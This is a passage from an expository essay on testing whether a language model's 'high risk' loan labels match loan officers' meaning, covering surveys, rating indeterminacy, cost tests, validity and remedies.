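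Sometimes no informative cases exist. If well-paid tenants never apply to the bank, a researcher can invent one, with a large salary and a spotless record, and run the file through the software. This works if everyone would agree that the invented person is safe and if the software receives the facts that make him safe. It would not have worked for blood pressure in the hospital study, because the score used insurance claims and not test results. Two invented patients with the same claims would get the same score whatever their blood pressure. An invented file may also be so unlike the training data that its score is close to arbitrary.

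In lending, the informative cases may be missing because of the lender's own decisions. "Likely to default" and "likely to default even after passing the officers' check" apply differently to the renters whom the officers turned away, who have no repayment record. The bank therefore can't tell from old loans which property the score tracks, however many loans it has. Lending to some of those renters at random would create the missing cases.

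A third property, such as age, can also interfere. If safe renters are younger than safe owners, a score that follows age will seem to follow renting. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain that many causal explanations can fit the same data, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. They suggest, for example, giving health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. But they warn that few aspects of a complex concept such as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination.

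The method also depends on someone thinking of the right properties to compare. If a credit score tracks a spending pattern that no banker has noticed, nobody will know to look for safe borrowers with that pattern.

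## How to test for shared meaning in a decision setting

Suppose a bank wants a language model to read loan files and label some applicants "high risk" for its loan officers. Before relying on the model, the bank could test whether the model uses the phrase as the officers do. The test can combine methods from the surveys, experiments and audits described so far, although nobody seems to have used them all together on this phrase.

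### Stating the outcome and purpose first

The bank should first write down what the label describes and how it will be used. It might say that "high risk" describes an applicant's chance, compared with the bank's other applicants, of falling more than 90 days behind on a card debt within two years, and that officers will use the label to choose files for closer review. Otherwise, the bank could later interpret the label in whatever way makes the results look best.

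Social scientists disagree about how much this first step requires. Jacobs and Wallach explain in *Measurement and Fairness* that in some traditions researchers must agree on a single understanding of a concept before anyone measures it, while in others they need only say which understanding they are using. Jacobs and Wallach prefer the second rule because people often need to measure concepts they still dispute. This rule also suits "high risk", since the bank can specify the outcome without pretending that everyone agrees on how much risk is high.

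### Collecting both curves from the same files

The human answers should come from the officers who will act on the label. Each officer reads files that differ only in the stated chance of default, perhaps from 5% to 45% in steps of five points, and says whether the applicant is high risk. The officers should see the files in random order and judge them again some weeks later. Comparing the two rounds helps to show whether officers disagree with each other or are each unsure.

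Small samples give rough curves. If 73% of 50 officers call the applicant with a 25% chance of default high risk, the share among all such officers could easily be 12 points higher or lower. With 200 officers, the margin is about 6 points.

The model then labels the same files in fresh sessions, with the instructions and randomness setting that the bank will use in practice. Petridis and colleagues similarly kept models at their default randomness because most people use chat interfaces that don't let them change it. The bank should also vary the wording of its request, because it can learn little about the phrase "high risk" from a curve that moves whenever the wording changes.

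A second set of files should leave out the chance of default and ask the model for both a probability and a label. As in the triage studies, this helps to distinguish a model that misjudges the danger from one that uses an unusual cut-off for the label. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder) gives some support for asking directly. It collected 16 judgements and decisions from each model on every case, then estimated the single degree of belief that best explained them all. The probabilities that models stated were relatively good measures of this belief, especially for the most capable models. The belief itself may still be wrong, so the bank must also check the stated probabilities against repayment records.

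### Why overall agreement can mislead

The bank can now compare whether each curve rises with the chance of default, where it reaches its midpoint of one half, and how steep it is there. It can also compare how much answers to the same file vary between people or between runs of the model.

A single agreement rate can hide large differences in these features. Suppose that the share of "high risk" answers at a chance of default p, in percentage points, is

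share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p − m)/s))

where m is the midpoint and a larger s makes the curve more gradual. The officers have m = 20 and s = 5, and the model has m = 30 and s = 1. Of the bank's applicants, 45% have a 10% chance of default, 10% have a 25% chance and 45% have a 40% chance.

| Chance of default | Share of applicants | Officers who say "high risk" | Model runs that say "high risk" | Two random officers agree | Model and a random officer agree |
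|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 88.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 73.1% | 0.7% | 60.7% | 27.2% |
| 40% | 45% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| All applicants | 100% | | | 85.0% | 86.5% |

Two answers agree if both are "high risk" or neither is. At 25%, the model's answer and a random officer's are both "high risk" in 0.731 × 0.007 of cases and neither is in 0.269 × 0.993, so they agree in about 27% of cases.

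Overall, the model agrees with a random officer slightly more often than another officer would, even though it almost never calls the applicant at 25% high risk and nearly three-quarters of the officers do. Its consistency on the easier files offsets that disagreement. At 10%, about one officer in eight says "high risk" and so disagrees with most colleagues. The model always gives the majority answer for that applicant, so it agrees with more people than the average officer does.

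The agreement rate also depends on the mix of applicants, even when neither the model nor the officers change how they use the phrase. If 80% of applicants had a 25% chance of default and the rest were split evenly between 10% and 40%, the model would agree with a random officer only 40% of the time, compared with 66% for two officers. The bank should therefore report agreement separately at each level of risk and include many borderline files in the test, even if few real applicants are borderline.

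A test for shared meaning needs to compare the spread of answers as well as their averages. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's average pleasantness ratings of pictures had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, but its twenty simulated participants gave more uniform answers than the people did. A bank that looked only at the correlation would miss this difference.

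The gap at 25% doesn't prove that the model means something different by "high risk". If each officer has an exact personal cut-off, the curve implies that about 12% of them put it above 30%. The model could be using the phrase as these officers do. But a bank that replaced its whole staff with one of these officers would treat many borderline applicants differently, so the gap matters to the bank whether or not it reflects a difference in meaning.

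### When more than one label is reasonable

Asking officers to choose one label hides part of what they think. An officer may say "high risk" because no other label would be acceptable, or because she had to choose and slightly preferred it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call the second situation rating indeterminacy, meaning that a rater considers more than one rating correct or reasonable. A related workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, lists vague concepts among the causes of indeterminacy.

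One remedy is to ask each rater for a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable. In an invented example, 100 officers at each of two banks put an applicant's risk at 25%. When they have to choose one label, 73 at each bank say "high risk" and 27 say "not high risk".

| Labels the officer would accept | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Only "high risk" | 73 | 33 |
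| Either label | 0 | 60 |
| Only "not high risk" | 27 | 7 |

If the model's output is "not high risk", 27 officers at the first bank would accept it, compared with 67 at the second. The forced choices alone can't distinguish the two banks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove this limit more generally in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper. As a simple fix, they suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

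The missing information can reverse a comparison between models. In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues compared models' judgements of whether online comments were toxic with those of human raters. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label. Each rater had chosen only one option, so the researchers had to assume how often those who hadn't chosen "toxic" would still have accepted it. When they assumed this would never happen, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human decision on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. When they assumed it would happen 40% of the time, Claude matched on 42% and Mistral on 100%.

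In the final version, which covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a model by its agreement with forced choices could give a result up to 31% worse than selecting it with response sets. The size of the loss will vary with the task, and these results don't show how loan officers would answer. But the extra question adds little work, and without it the bank can't distinguish labels its officers would reject from labels they would accept but not choose first.

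A majority vote would discard even more, because it would make "high risk" the correct answer at 25% and treat the other 27% of officers as mistaken. The bank should keep the proportions, then decide openly what share of officers must find a label acceptable before the model may use it. Guerdan and colleagues describe the corresponding cut-off in content moderation as a policy choice, since rating data cannot set it.

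### Changing the comparison class, the costs and other facts

The next step is to change something that ought to affect when the phrase applies and see whether both curves move alike. The bank could tell one group of officers that 5% of its customers default and another group that 41% do, then ask both groups about the same applicant, who has a 25% chance of defaulting. It could also lower the loss per default from $4,000 to $2,000. The bank would give the model the same versions.

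The officers' answers should be the standard here, even if they don't follow the cost formula. The mental health professionals surveyed by Gale and colleagues had similar cut-offs for serious self-harm and brief nausea, which the formula would not predict. Research on words such as "likely" gives another reason not to assume which way the cut-off moves as outcomes get worse. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people read these words as implying higher probabilities when an event is common and, with the base rate held constant, when its consequences are severe. If people read "high risk" the same way, they would reserve it for larger probabilities when a default was more costly, whereas the formula lowers the cut-off.

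Suppose the officers' midpoint falls from 20% to 14% when a default becomes more expensive, and the model's falls from 30% to 24%. The model still uses the phrase less readily than the officers, but it responds to costs as they do. If its midpoint stays at 30%, it may be applying a fixed rule. A model whose midpoint stayed at 20% would match the officers in the first round, but its response to costs would be less like theirs than that of the model that moved from 30% to 24%.

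In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this step without a human comparison. Four models labelled 768 women's risk of developing diabetes "high" or "low", while the researchers varied how much worse one kind of error was than the other. A model passes their mirror test if it moves towards "high" when a missed case goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and towards "low" when a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case. When the number increased, the models mostly moved in the same direction whichever error it described. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test and also put the intermediate ratios in the right order.

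That study tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, both much older than the GPT-5.4 that followed cost instructions closely in the triage experiment by Yamin and colleagues, so the result may not apply to current models. The mirror test is still useful, because testing costs in only one direction can't distinguish a model that understands them from one that reacts to large numbers.

Finally, the bank should add cases that have some of the candidate properties but not others, such as well-paid tenants who are unlikely to default. If two files both state a 25% chance of default and differ only in whether the applicant rents, a label about the chance of default should be the same for both. If the model labels renters "high risk" more often in such pairs and the officers don't, renting is affecting the model's labels.

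The bank must also check that the model uses the stated probability rather than its own estimate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave language models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or withhold it. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated one, while OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated one. A model like Tulu 3 might call renters high risk more often because it estimates their risk at more than the stated 25%, not because it uses the label differently.

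### What measurement theory adds

Jacobs and Wallach treat a score as a measurement of something that nobody can observe directly, and ask two broad questions about it. Reliability is whether similar cases get similar results, including at different times. Validity is whether the results mean what they are supposed to mean and are useful. They divide validity into seven aspects, which apply to a "high risk" label as follows:

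| Aspect of validity | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible to an experienced officer? |
| Content | Does the label cover everything relevant to the stated kind of risk, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of that risk that the bank has good reason to trust? |
| Discriminant | Does it vary with something else, such as renting, more than it should? |
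| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model didn't use, such as later requests for debt advice? |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know, such as the effect of losing a job on repayment? |
| Consequences | What happens to applicants and to the bank when officers use it? |

Comparing application curves mainly tests convergent validity, and the results can be falsely reassuring if the officers share the model's mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, whose scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. Similarly, officers who learned the job from biased lending records might agree closely with a model trained on those records. The bank therefore needs repayment data and the renter comparison as well as the curves.

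Reliability is harder to judge when a word is vague. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a scoring system rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching had probably changed little. A bank should likewise worry if a clearly safe applicant gets a different label each week. But when the risk is 25%, officers disagree and may change their minds about the label. A model that always gives the same label in such a case is more consistent than the officers, but it conveys less of the doubt about whether "high risk" applies. The bank can keep the consistency and still convey that doubt by having the model always report the case as borderline.

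Jacobs and Wallach also treat validity as a matter of degree, so the test has no natural pass mark. The results may justify using the label to choose which files to review but not to refuse loans. Some banks might save officers' time by having a second language model check the first one's labels, but the second model's judgements need the same scrutiny. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models used as checkers.

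### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Liu and colleagues averaged the activations for women who developed diabetes and for women who didn't, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then classified other women by how far along this direction their activations lay. The method ranked the women by risk about as well as conventional classifiers, with an AUC of about 0.83. Using a similar direction, they could also tell whether the prompt had described missed cases or false alarms as worse.

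The models' activations therefore contained information about both the risk and the costs, even though most of the labels didn't respond to costs correctly. The labels alone could not have shown whether the models had lost that information or failed to use it. Shifts in the activations coincided with changes in the labels only in the two larger models. For a bank, such a finding would suggest that explaining the costs more fully probably won't be enough to correct the labels.

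The prompt stated the costs, so finding some trace of them in the activations is unsurprising and doesn't show what the label means. A direction that separates women by diabetes risk may largely follow their blood sugar, just as one that separates borrowers by whether they default might follow whether they rent.

Other researchers study words instead of cases. For each of 28 scales, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) averages the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites to get a direction, then checks whether other words lie along it in the order that human ratings suggest. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) also tests whether scales that correlate in people's ratings point in similar directions inside a model. These methods could show whether a model places "risky" near "dangerous", but not whether it would call an applicant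 at 25% "high risk".

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them, because it can show what affects the output. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) does this for words on a scale, where using a weaker word often suggests that a stronger one doesn't apply, as "some" suggests "not all". Four models rarely favoured such readings at first, but did so much more often after the researchers altered their activations. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) looks for a direction that controls how uncertain a model's wording sounds. To test the effect of renting, a researcher could push a model's activations for an applicant along a "renter" direction and see whether "high risk" became more common. This might help when real files contain no safe renters, though it could also disturb other things the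 model represents.

### The objection that behaviour never settles reference

No test of this kind proves that a model and an officer refer to the same property by "high risk", because countless properties fit any finite set of answers. Examining the model's activations doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to interpret them.

The bank, however, only needs to rule out properties that would lead its officers to make different decisions, such as renting or being unlike past customers. It already applies this standard to new employees, whom it trusts once they have judged a varied set of files sensibly.

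The test also uses evidence other than the software's behaviour. Suppose two banks buy identical software, but one defines the outcome as a payment 90 days late and the other as a loan that is never repaid. Every experiment on the software would give the same result at both banks. But if labels get their meaning from the people who issue them, "high risk" refers to a different outcome at each bank. The written statement of the outcome shows this difference, which is another reason to begin with it.

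Interpretationist philosophers would give behaviour a larger role. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the most capable models came close to this standard. Estimates of a single belief from one set of a model's answers predicted most of the variation in its other answers. Smolin and Wilder discuss the interpretationist view without assuming that it is correct, and they named the event in each question, so their results don't show what a model means by an undefined "high risk".

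Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still say that the model's words have only the meaning readers give them. Even if they are right, the bank would have a reason to run the test, because it would show how often officers who read the label in their usual way form true beliefs about applicants.

### Measuring the ambiguity of a definition

If the curves differ, the bank may decide to define "high risk" in its instructions. A recent measure could help it to choose the wording. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score a rule by how much people disagree about its application to particular cases. They ask each person whether the rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A person who answers no to both gets a value of 0.5, halfway between a clear yes and a clear no. If x is the average value for a case, the disagreement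 score is

4x(1 − x)

This is 0 when everyone firmly agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly balanced. The rule's score, called DELTA, is the average over all cases. If we treat the officers' shares in the worked example as values of x, the scores are 0.42 at a 10% chance of default, 0.79 at 25% and 0.07 at 40%.

The score also divides exactly into disagreement between people and indecision within each person. If ten officers judge one applicant, and five firmly say "high risk" while five firmly say "not high risk", the score is 1, all from disagreement. If all ten say that neither description clearly applies, the score is also 1, but all from indecision. A more precise definition might help in both cases, but discussion between officers is more likely to help in the first.

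DELTA can't show whether officers and a model share a meaning. If 73% of officers and 27% of model runs call an applicant high risk, both groups score 0.79, even though most officers apply the label and most model runs don't. The scores also depend on which cases are chosen, so a bank could make almost any definition look clear by testing it on applicants at 1% and 90% risk. DELTA is useful for comparing several definitions on the same borderline files with the same officers.

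Using language models in place of the officers would be cheaper but less reliable. Dong and colleagues compared simulated raters with people on 20 university speech policies, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.48. The simulated raters did better than a model asked directly how ambiguous each policy was, but the correlation is only moderate and comes from a single subject far from lending.

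### Moving the cut-off, publishing the probability or defining the term

Moving the cut-off is the obvious remedy when only the midpoint differs. If the bank lowered the model's midpoint from 30% to 20% and left its steepness unchanged, the model would agree with a random officer 73% of the time for applicants at 25%, and 91% of the time overall. It would still label an applicant at 25% "high risk" without qualification, even though more than a quarter of the officers would disagree. The new cut-off might also stop matching the officers' if the comparison class or the costs changed.

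Telling a model to use a different cut-off may not work. When researchers raised the stated threshold by 40 percentage points in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the thresholds that OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 actually used rose by only 7 to 31 points, and Tulu 3's fell. Tulu 3 followed the threshold much better when given bare numbers without a real question, so a bank should test the instruction on full loan files. A safer design is to have the model estimate the probability and let ordinary software apply the cut-off, if the estimates are well calibrated.

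Publishing the probability can correct a misreading of the label. A loan officer who takes "high risk" to mean about 60%, as court staff did, will badly misjudge an applicant at 25% unless she sees that figure and accepts it. She also needs to know the outcome, the period and the comparison class. She may still wonder whether 25% is high, but she can judge that herself, and two officers who disagree about it will at least know that they agree on the applicant's probability.

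Defining the term helps most when people have different outcomes or comparison classes in mind. With a definition such as "more than a 20% chance of being 90 days late within two years", anyone who knows the applicant's probability can check the label. But the definition helps only readers who see and remember it. A definition in words, such as "unlikely to keep up with payments", leaves more room for disagreement. Dong and colleagues cite research in which interpreters of the same written principles for AI systems agreed only 73% of the time.

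The bank can combine the remedies by printing "25% chance of being 90 days late within two years; we call anything above 20% high risk". If it has to choose one, the probability with its outcome is usually best, because an officer can't work out the probability from a label and needs it to apply her own standard. None of the three remedies is enough if the model's judgements track whether applicants rent instead of how likely they are to default. In that case, the bank would have to change the model's training data or its inputs and test it again.
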